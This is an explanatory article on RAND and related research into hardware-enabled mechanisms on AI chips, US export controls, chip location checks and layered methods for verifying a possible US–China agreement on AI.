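# RAND's research on hardware-enabled mechanisms and verifying US–China AI agreements

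## AI chips, export controls and the problem of checking compliance

RAND is a US nonprofit research organisation that studies public policy. Since 2024 its staff have written much of the public work on whether a government can check that foreign companies obey its restrictions on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and whether rival governments can check each other's compliance with an agreed restriction. The work began with hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), which are security features in an AI chip or related hardware that enforce, or help to enforce, a rule on the chip's use. A January 2024 paper examined whether HEMs could support US export rules. A July 2025 paper described six layers of verification for agreements between states, and RAND authors have since written about what the US should seek from China.

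An AI chip is a high-end processor that developers use to train and run AI models, usually with many others in a data center. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes, counted in operations.

### Why limits on AI tend to become limits on chips

Training a frontier model, one at the edge of what AI can currently do, uses thousands of AI chips for months. These chips have to be shipped and housed, they use a great deal of electricity, and few companies can make them. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, designs its chips and relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. People can therefore count chips, at least roughly, even when the owners don't want them counted. In November 2026, for instance, Reuters reported that around 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China, according to The Express Tribune's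 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

No one could count copies of a model in the same way. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it at almost no cost. The algorithms behind it spread through papers, code and people who change jobs.

Counting chips is not enough to control compute, because a company can rent time on chips that it never imports. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describe this cloud access as the easiest way around the export rules. Experts in their working group also raised a problem with monitoring it. If a customer can split one large job across roughly ten clusters of chips, a regulator has to set its monitoring threshold about ten times lower than the size of job it worries about, and a threshold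 that low starts to cover universities and start-ups.

### The US chip controls

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers these controls, added two entries to its control list. Classification 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain them, so that a buyer cannot avoid the rule by ordering a whole server.

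The 2022 version of 3A090 controlled a chip only if it met two thresholds, one for how fast it calculated and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second or more). Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its controlled A100 chip but exchanged data more slowly.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. The revised rule relies on *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip. It covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under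 the strictest part of the rule if its density reaches 5.92.

In late 2026 the United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Since January, however, it has considered applications to sell the older H200 case by case. Another rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips bound for data centers anywhere in the world that rent out significant compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Few H200s are likely to reach China soon, since Beijing restricts their import and Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped shipping them, The Express Tribune reported.

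### Enforcement, verification and the choice of rule

Discussions of "checking compliance" tend to run together three jobs that need different tools.

The US government has to enforce its export rules, by preventing or punishing breaches, on foreign buyers who never agreed to them. The November rule, for example, applies when a data center, or a group of linked data centers, provides Chinese and certain other foreign customers with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. An H200 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. To apply the rule, officials have to learn who the customers are, how many chips serve them and whether two sites count as one.

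Detecting a breach also does not guarantee enforcement. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and its agents carried out on-site checks with Singapore's police in 2025, according to a government statement quoted by ABC News. Yet the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after a public scandal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the department had stalled the listing for months despite pressure from the Treasury Secretary. If those reports are right, better chip tracking would not have helped much, because the department was slow to act on the suspicions it already had.

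Verification between states starts from a rule that both sides have accepted. Each government needs evidence that the other complies, and each must accept inspection in return. The evidence must persuade a rival that assumes the worst about whoever built the measuring device, and collecting it must not expose military or commercial secrets. The United States and China have no agreed limit on AI to verify, though CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that their leaders had taken a step towards regular contact in September 2026.

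A limit can be perfectly enforced or verified and still do nothing for safety, so the choice of rule matters separately. Rhodium Group estimated what would happen if Washington shut off unregulated remote access, stopped chip smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. These steps would raise the 2027 ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if China's own chip production grew slowly, but 5 if it grew well. The same controls, equally enforced, could therefore produce ratios that differ more than threefold, depending on Chinese chip production, which the controls do not govern.

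Even a reliable forecast of that ratio would not show whether a wide gap reduces danger. According to Rhodium Group, one camp, which includes the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the United States can safely slow its own frontier work only if China slows down too. The opposing camp, whose best-known member is Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, expects tighter controls to speed up Chinese self-reliance. Tang and Tran complain, with some justification, that the United States has never settled whether its policy aims to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely influence the conditions under which it grows. Until it does, it is hard to say what would count as successful enforcement.

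#### An example: asking a chip where it is

Location verification can help enforce export controls, but it fails as a way to verify an agreement. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. If a chip licensed for Malaysia replies too slowly to a server near there, or stops replying, an inspector has a reason to visit.

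Even a rough location is useful to an American regulator. Tang and Tran report that early prototypes place a chip only to within a few hundred miles, but their working group valued the method as a way to decide which chips deserve attention. Nvidia already has software that can indicate which country some of its newer chips are running in. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks through site inspections, company attestations or location signals. The US chip industry's trade association called the bill's demands potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

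Suppose that Washington and Beijing had agreed to limit their largest training runs, and that Washington proposed the same system as the check. Even if its timing measurements were flawless, both governments would have reasons to object. China's most sensitive data centers would have to use American-designed chips that exchange coded messages with servers China does not control. Beijing would have only American assurances that the messages carried nothing except proof of location, and that no one could use the channel to switch the chips off. Tang and Tran note that monitoring conditions already raise a buyer country's counterintelligence concerns and give it a motive to rely on its own hardware. The system would also give Beijing no information about American data centers and Washington none about Chinese-made chips.

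### RAND and its publications

Much of RAND's work on AI and chips comes from its Technology and Security Policy Center, which studies how powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses affect competition between states. The center's funding is partly philanthropic, and one of its 2024 reports credits "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that already took catastrophic risks from AI seriously and had long funded research on them, granted RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND says that it discloses funding sources and protects its researchers' independence, and that its publications do not necessarily reflect the views of its clients and sponsors.

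RAND's formats differ in how much checking stands behind them:

- Research reports go through RAND's formal quality assurance, including peer review, and carry the most institutional weight. The reviewers may be colleagues: the 2024 report just mentioned thanks two, both from RAND.
- Working papers circulate findings early so that other specialists can comment, generally before the full review and editing that a research report receives.
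- Expert Insights are shorter papers that offer a researcher's perspective on a current policy issue. They also go through review, but they lean more on the author's judgement than on new evidence.
- Commentaries are opinion articles. They draw on the author's expertise and often on earlier research, and a reader should weigh them as opinion.

RAND does not state official positions in any of these formats. Format is also an imperfect guide to quality, since a detailed working paper on chip security may give readers far more argument they can check than a polished commentary on diplomacy does.

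### When states have managed to govern a technology

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) makes the wider case for looking to hardware by comparing AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, concludes that AI may suit a broad international structure like the one for nuclear technology if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor and control.

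Nuclear technology met all of those conditions. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave its arsenal up. Vermeer stresses that efforts to stop the spread concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems. Governments also guarded nuclear secrets, but they could not take back a leaked secret or stop a determined state from working out the physics for itself.

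Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. For about two decades the United States treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Determined users obtained strong encryption anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign competitors. To comply with the rules, developers also built weakened "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security holes from that practice in 2023. Later government attempts to insert backdoors, hidden means of access, deepened public mistrust. This history is a concern for HEMs. Chips are physical assets, which puts them closer to the nuclear case in Vermeer's comparison, but a government-mandated control feature in a commercial product looks much like the encryption policy that failed.

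The governance of genetic engineering depended largely on agreement among researchers. In the early 1970s, biologists voluntarily halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA. About 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on the restrictions under which research could resume. The research community was small and largely shared a view of the danger. Vermeer found no such consensus on AI in 2024, and notes that developers promptly ignored a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments, as did many of the people who had signed it.

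Four cases cannot establish which conditions are necessary. Vermeer chose them largely because influential people were already citing them as models for governing AI, and he presents them as sources of lessons rather than as a test. He also says that controlling specialised chips might no longer achieve much if people could easily build dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

He also writes that an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, should assure other nations that they can enjoy AI's benefits without building their own research and development infrastructure. But China has held back imports of the H200 chip to depend less on American technology, The Express Tribune reported, even while its companies run short of computing power.

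## 2024: chip features to enforce export rules

An export rule based on a chip's performance sets the same licence requirement for a hospital that needs 20 chips to run finished models as for a laboratory that wants 20,000 for a training run, although the US government mainly fears the training run. When BIS revised its chip rule in October 2023, it therefore asked the public for technical solutions that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful models.

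The RAND working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues, January 2024, WR-A3056-1) explores whether the US government could exempt a chip from export control classifications 3A090 and 4A090 if its manufacturer builds suitable limits into it. Seven RAND researchers, including Vermeer, wrote the paper. Under this arrangement, the manufacturer would keep a market for the chip, ordinary customers would get a good chip, and the limits would stay in place even if someone resold it.

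Exempting chips with a built-in limit from the export rule is worthwhile only if the limit is harder to defeat than the rule is to evade. Exempt chips would be exported in large numbers. If a government later found that the limit had been broken, it could stop new sales but could not recover the chips already sold.

### Offline licensing

Kulp and colleagues examined two mechanisms, offline licensing and the fixed set. A chip with offline licensing works at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence. The issuer might be a government agency, or the manufacturer acting under an agency's rules. The owner applies to the issuer, stating who will use the chip and, if the rules require it, what for. If the issuer approves, it produces a small file that identifies the individual chip, sets an allowance of use and carries a digital signature (a code that only the holder of a secret key can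 produce but anyone can check). The mechanism is called "offline" because the owner can load this file onto the chip without an internet connection.

The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence belongs to this chip and that the owner hasn't already used it up. It then counts down the allowance as it works. When nothing remains, the chip stops or drops to a much lower capacity until the owner loads a new licence. An issuer that loses confidence in a buyer can therefore decline to renew the licence instead of sending a shutdown command, and a smuggled chip loses most or all of its capacity once its allowance runs out.

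The issuer could tell a large user from a small one by the number of licences each needed, without seeing any data or code. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 2.6 × 10^21 in 30 days of continuous work. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A run of that size would use about 39,000 monthly licences, and more in practice, because chips rarely reach their peak speed. The hospital with 20 chips would need 20 a month. But the issuer could not tell a large training run from a large business answering customers' questions, unless it asked and could check the answer.

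The length of the licence is a compromise. A chip keeps working until its current licence runs out, so a long licence gives a buyer who breaks the rules months of computing, while a short one makes every honest customer depend on an office in another country that might be slow or change its policy.

Offline licensing may not need a new chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, described a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions. The chip would need three fairly common security features. It must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, block reversion to older versions (which would lack the licence check), and have protected memory for recording how much of a licence the owner has used. Public documentation suggests that the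 H100 has all three. Petrie estimated that existing chips with these features could support the scheme within a year, but conceded that it would remain open to physical attack without changes to the hardware.

### The fixed set

A fixed set limits which chips can work together, but not how long they run. The manufacturer assigns each chip to a group before sale. Chips in the group can identify one another and exchange data at full speed, but their connections to anything outside it are slow.

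This hinders large training runs because developers split each run across many chips, which usually have to pool their results after each small step before any of them can start the next. If a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes, each copy of the model has to exchange about 200 gigabytes with the others at every step. That takes half a second over a link of 400 gigabytes a second but more than three minutes over a link of one gigabyte a second, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Using a finished model is much less demanding, because a few chips can hold it and the text sent in and out may amount to a few kilobytes.

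The link-speed test in the 2022 export rule used the same idea but proved too mild. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, whose links were slowed like the A800's. A fixed set would have to slow connections to outside chips far more than that. This would be feasible because connections within the set stay fast.

A set of 2,048 chips would have let DeepSeek train V3 without exceeding the limit, while a set of a few dozen would also shut out many legitimate customers. A safe size becomes outdated because each generation of chips gives a set of the same size more computing power. Training methods that need less frequent exchange of results weaken the mechanism further.

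A fixed set takes less work for governments than offline licensing, which requires an office to process renewals for years after the sale. But it also gives them less control, because the set keeps working even if the buyer passes the whole set on to a military laboratory.

### Securing a chip against its owner

Either mechanism relies on a chip held by the party it restricts, and in the case of export controls that party may have access to a state's laboratories. Kulp and colleagues therefore considered threats to HEMs and protections against them, as well as the policy uses. In general, an opponent can attack the physical chip, exploit flaws in the code that makes the check, or target the people and systems that write the code and sign the licences. Defences include signed firmware, secure storage for keys, and packaging that resists tampering or records it.

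The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* in the same month as the RAND paper. CNAS (2024) proposed strengthening chip defences in stages, starting with firmware licences as an extra precaution on exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident chips would come next. They could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally visit, so this stage also depends on a government's access to foreign data centers. Tamper-proof chips were the long-term aim.

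Rohlf (2024), a security practitioner, recommended both papers but was doubtful about the idea they share. He thought HEMs closely resemble digital rights management (DRM), the technology that film and software companies use to control what buyers do with their purchases. He argued that a HEM would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value, and he expected any flaw to be found and exploited. CNAS had cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected processor that has largely withstood attack, as a hopeful precedent. Rohlf replied that an adversary trying to escape export controls would invest far more than anyone invests in unlocking a phone.

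The comparison with DRM is fair about the design but too pessimistic about the consequences of failure. Someone who defeats the protection on a film can give copies to the whole world, while someone who defeats it on a chip has only that chip. As Rohlf himself pointed out, what matters is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If a single software flaw opens every chip of a given model, an attacker has to find it only once, and HEMs fail the way DRM does. If each chip requires its own expensive laboratory work, a government can tolerate some losses, because a useful training cluster needs thousands of chips.

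Rohlf also argued that HEMs offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has one, since an adversary will take the easiest route to compute. The exemption bargain partly answers this, because American chips without a HEM would stay under export control and a buyer could not simply order those instead. But the bargain doesn't cover smuggled chips, older chips already abroad or chips China makes for itself, and his objection gets stronger as these become more common.

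Kulp returned to the subject with a wider group of hardware specialists, including Petrie. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) listed among the promising mechanisms offline licensing, secure location reporting, and ways for a chip to produce trustworthy measurements of its workload without exposing private data. They still saw problems to solve, including tampering by states, privacy, cost, and the time it takes to get a feature from design into chips on sale. Kulp was a RAND fellow at the time, and the paper states that its views are not RAND's.

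### The April 2024 workshop

Three months after the RAND paper appeared, 13 experts met in a virtual workshop to consider four options for HEMs. Kulp, Siu and Heim published an account of the workshop for RAND in June 2025. The participants did not think any single mechanism would be enough. They suggested that simpler mechanisms with narrower purposes might be more secure than ambitious ones, and that governments could make HEMs a condition of particular sales.

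Thirteen invited people can point out objections that a designer has missed, but establishing how long a chip would survive a determined attack takes a prototype and a team trying to break it. Their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks, because the organisers chose them. The preference for simplicity deserves more weight than a count of supporters would give it, because it matches long experience in computer security, where every added function is another place for a flaw. The suggestion about sales deals also makes practical sense. A government negotiating one large sale can ask for inspection rights along with the chip feature, and it can try a mechanism on one buyer before imposing it on all of them.

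Calls for caution about HEMs in 2024 came from inside RAND as well as outside. Lennart Heim, a leading researcher on the idea, had co-written both the January paper and the workshop account. In a personal essay, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024), he warned against advocating HEMs before anyone had established what they could deliver. He argued that policymakers who believed a secure chip was nearly ready might relax controls that already worked, or mandate a weak design that opponents would then break in public.

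### From limiting chips to locating them

The RAND paper's bargain, in which a security feature could release a chip from export controls, kept some support. In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* proposed sparing chips with defined security features from new export restrictions. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would instead require chips in classifications 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Chips with these mechanisms would remain under export controls.

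The bill's required mechanisms are also much more modest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism would have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the law takes effect. That wording favours location checks and audits over offline licensing and fixed sets. It also requires only detection, so a chip found in China could keep working at full speed.

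Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill's "periodic" on-site audits do not have to be random, so a company could move its chips before the auditors arrive. The department could fix that in its rules.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passage but not yet law. Newsroom America reported in November that it was one of three chip-security bills lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the committee's chip measures for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, presumably the same three. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of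 chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. As of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the final text, so it was not known whether the location requirement would survive or what exactly it would say.

#### What location checks can do

Location verification has moved ahead of the other mechanisms partly because it needs less new engineering. rebuilding.tech's policy proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, notes that checks based on signal delay can use functions already present on advanced chips, while some other mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that these checks are also harder to fool than satellite positioning, though much less precise. An owner can make a chip seem farther from the server by delaying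 its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

In October 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published the most thorough assessment so far of ways to track AI chips. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation (including satellite positioning, inference from network connections and signal timing). They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), an interview for CSET's newsletter, Feldgoise said that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The team recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

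They then simulated the costs in more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. This result doesn't depend on a single guess about any of the numbers they varied, though their model could still have left out something that matters. Feldgoise stressed that signal timing has serious limitations and that inspections remain useful for following up leads. He expected location checks to raise smugglers' costs, but said it was impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

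CSET estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Tang and Tran had earlier reported a few hundred miles for early prototypes. Accuracy depends heavily on having servers nearby, because light in optical fibre covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, and each extra millisecond of network delay adds some 60 miles to the possible distance. An accuracy of 20 miles is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a location check can't show whether a chip lawfully in Malaysia is working for a customer in Beijing.

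On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia gave no start date, Voltgrid News reported. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The requirement is close to the workshop's idea of attaching a mechanism to a sale, except that the seller sets the condition. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, while by one estimate that Tavenner cites, more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

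## 2025: six ways to verify an agreement between states

Nvidia's location software can help show a US official that a chip is in Malaysia, but two governments that had agreed to limit AI would need to know what each other's chips were computing. Each would also have to allow for a rival willing to spend heavily on cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that could satisfy a government in that position.

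In July 2025, RAND published a working paper by Mauricio Baker, Kulp and Heim of RAND, Oliver Marks of the University of Bristol, and Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. They collected more than 20 verification methods from the literature, looked for ways to cheat each one, and then looked for countermeasures. They also interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as hardware security and machine learning, mainly to find errors and gaps. Their findings concern designs, because they did not build or attack any device.

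### What a government would have to check

The paper covers only AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A much lower threshold would extend verification to people's homes, because 100 high-end gaming processors have about the computing power of 33 H100s. Under the higher threshold, however, someone running a dangerous finished model on a few chips may escape notice.

Within that scope, the paper covers any rule that an inspector could check by examining a model, its data or its code. One example is a rule that developers must test whether large models can help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing them widely. The paper leaves open whether such a rule would make anyone safer, how to punish a violator and which organisation should do the checking.

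In their scheme, a "Prover" declares which large groups of chips it owns and what it has run on them. A "Verifier" then has four things to establish:

- The declared uses are accurate, so the declared code and data really did produce the declared model.
- The declared uses meet the rules. An honest declaration can still describe a forbidden training run.
- The known data centers did no other large-scale work.
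- The Prover has no large hidden data center, and no large collection of chips scattered over many small sites.

A Prover that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely, so the arrangement is only about as strong as the weakest of these four checks. Simpler rules need fewer checks. For example, a Verifier needs only the last check to verify a cap on the number of chips a country owns, because the cap applies however the chips are used.

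Baker and colleagues use "layer" for a set of similar methods that together cover all four checks. They describe six.

### Security features inside the chip

The on-chip layer relies mainly on secure boot, which stops a chip from running system software unless an approved party has signed it. That software could make the chip produce a signed certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. A second feature, Confidential Computing, would let the Verifier test the Prover's model without seeing it. Both sides approve a test program in advance, and the hardware runs it on encrypted data and reveals only the result. More ambitiously, chips could be designed to work only with proof of compliance, perhaps through offline licensing, which would make a hidden data center useless.

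This layer could leave the smallest margin of error, because the evidence comes from inside the chip that runs the computation. But on-chip security features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers can fix some firmware after a sale but usually can't fix the silicon. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

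Rival states may also be unable to trust the chip's designer, a problem that export enforcement largely avoids. When the US government enforces its export rules, it distrusts the chip's owner but can work with Nvidia, which approves the firmware and can tell officials what the circuits do. If China's data centers ran on Huawei chips, an American Verifier would have to consider that Huawei might be helping the Chinese government cheat, either by approving firmware that issues false certificates or by hiding a circuit that does the same. A Chinese Verifier would have the same worry about Nvidia.

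The proposed remedy is laborious. The supplier would disclose the chip's design, and the Verifier would then take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the disclosed design. The Verifier would also have to search that design for backdoors. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys every chip in the sample.

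### Devices attached to the chips

Two further layers use separate devices. These can be simpler than an AI chip, and both governments can inspect them. Engineers could add some versions to chips already in use.

Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips for the Verifier to compare with the declared work. The best place for a tap is on the links between individual chips, but these links are proprietary and tightly packaged, and they carry around a terabyte a second. Tapping them would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Taps between servers are easier to build but miss what happens inside each server. They would also collect data quickly, since a tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Encryption can also hide the traffic unless the Prover shares the key. Even if the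 Verifier can read the data, it must still prove that the chips ran only the declared job, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

Analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as electricity use and temperature. Their readings can suggest how much work the chips did, but not which model the work produced, so the paper pairs them with partial re-execution. During training, the Prover saves snapshots of the model. The Verifier later picks neighbouring snapshots at random, repeats the training between them and checks that it reaches roughly the same result. It does this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the Verifier supplies and operates while the Prover controls what information leaves the room.

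A cheater could submit "training" code that ignores the data and copies in weights computed earlier. Researchers have defences against several such tricks, such as requiring a verifiably random order for the training data. They have tested these only in limited experiments, and nobody has shown that they would stop tricks that are still unknown.

These measures would not detect a hidden data center. To find one, the authors suggest tracking a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips sold before the scheme began would be harder to trace.

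#### An illustration of compute accounting

The sensors would support *compute accounting*, in which the Verifier estimates how much work the chips did and checks that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

Suppose a declared data center has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and that they average 40% of that speed (their *utilisation*) for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

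10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

If the Prover declares jobs that add up to 2 × 10^25 operations, about 1.1 × 10^25 need explaining.

The 40% utilisation figure is the most open to dispute. No simple meter measures it, and Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the code. The Prover could explain away the whole gap by claiming that its chips averaged 26%.

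The paper describes three ways to challenge such a claim. The Verifier could assume that the Prover ran its jobs about as efficiently as others run similar ones, and treat an unusually slow job as suspicious. It could estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. Or it could compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Assuming efficiency makes cheating harder, but it would also cast suspicion on honest operators with inefficient code. The paper suggests giving them technical help.

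If the Verifier's estimate of the total could be wrong by 10%, or 3.1 × 10^24 operations, the gap of 1.1 × 10^25 would still stand out because it is more than three times the possible error, but a secret job of 2 × 10^24 operations would not. The error equals the work of 1,000 chips over the same 90 days, which is slightly below the scale the authors set out to police.

But the error grows with the number of chips. For a country with a million such chips, 10% is 3.1 × 10^26 operations, three times the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US reporting order. Measuring more chips would average out random errors, but not an error common to all the measurements, such as a wrong assumption about efficiency. The paper acknowledges that devices outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared fraction. As countries install more chips, the same fraction would allow a larger secret project.

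### Employees and intelligence agencies

Personnel-based layers rely on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Data-center builders, suppliers and officials might also know about a violation.

A whistleblower programme would give staff a safe way to report a violation. Because a government could monitor its citizens' phones and computers, Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover regularly send relevant staff to an office that the Verifier secures. Every visit would last the same amount of time, to avoid revealing who had talked. Staff could also say whether the declarations about their own work were true. Regulators already run similar programmes in other industries, so this layer needs little new technology. However, a government might avoid exposure by confining the violation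 to a small, loyal and closely watched team.

Interviews could expose a violation even when employees collude to hide it, because their accounts may contradict one another. Interviews fail if the employees lie well enough. Better lie detectors would help, but the authors decline to recommend developing them because they could be abused.

National intelligence agencies could use informants, intercepted communications and hacking, none of which needs the Prover's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But intelligence is more adversarial than an agreed inspection and harder for other countries to check.

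The authors call the six layers "largely independent", but the three personnel layers seem less independent than that. If each had, for illustration, a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. But a government that confined the work to a few trusted people would weaken all three at once, and the combined chance could then be much closer to 50%. The layers that use technology have more varied weaknesses, so they would add more to the personnel layers than another way of questioning employees would.

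### What the authors concluded

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. They concluded that states could eventually build six layers that each give meaningful evidence of compliance. The personnel-based layers could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. The on-chip and off-chip layers "will likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" on the research and infrastructure problems they list.

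A government that signed an agreement soon would therefore depend mainly on human witnesses and intelligence gathering to verify it. Both may become less reliable as AI takes over more of the engineering, because a secret project would need fewer people. The paper predicts that such a project would still need managers and data-center staff, but there would be fewer of them to act as witnesses than in a large research team.

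Verification could also do harm, because the declarations would include model weights, data and code that a rival would want to steal. The authors therefore want tests to reveal as little as possible, ideally only a pass or a fail. They want both countries to use the same simple, openly published designs for taps and sensors, and in many cases to keep these devices off the internet. Interviewers would have to stay within an agreed list of subjects.

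Several of these safeguards depend on unfinished technology. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. Those partners were cooperating, however, and a hostile state would try much harder to extract secrets.

Chip licensing could also concentrate power, because a Verifier able to withhold licences could shut down a rival's AI industry. The paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, or having the Prover issue its own licences while the Verifier observes, which would give the Verifier information but no veto. The paper also limits verification to very large users so that it does not become general surveillance of computing.

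### Other assessments

In the same month, a team led from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative was more optimistic about timing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing but probably could within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They excluded AI-enabled weapons from this forecast, for which they expected verification to remain limited even after five years of such effort.

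They share the RAND researchers' doubts about new on-chip mechanisms. Designers would have to create the mechanisms, rivals would have to accept them, and the new chips would then take several more years to make up much of the world's supply. Devices separate from the chips might take only months of focused work to design, build and install, partly because older and more widely available factories could make them.

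The main part of their plan is a neutral data center that both countries build and secure together. During a training run, the Prover's equipment produces *cryptographic commitments*, short codes that commit the Prover to specific data without revealing it. The Prover later brings the data to the neutral center, where the codes show whether it is the same data. Both sides' tests then run there, and only the results leave the center.

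The two teams disagree more about personnel checks. Harack and colleagues think these are quick to set up and politically useful, but less suited to verifying an agreement on their own. In the RAND report, Baker's team counts them as three full layers. Where the teams agree, their opinions are not independent, because Brundage is an author of both reports and Baker's team thanks Harack for feedback.

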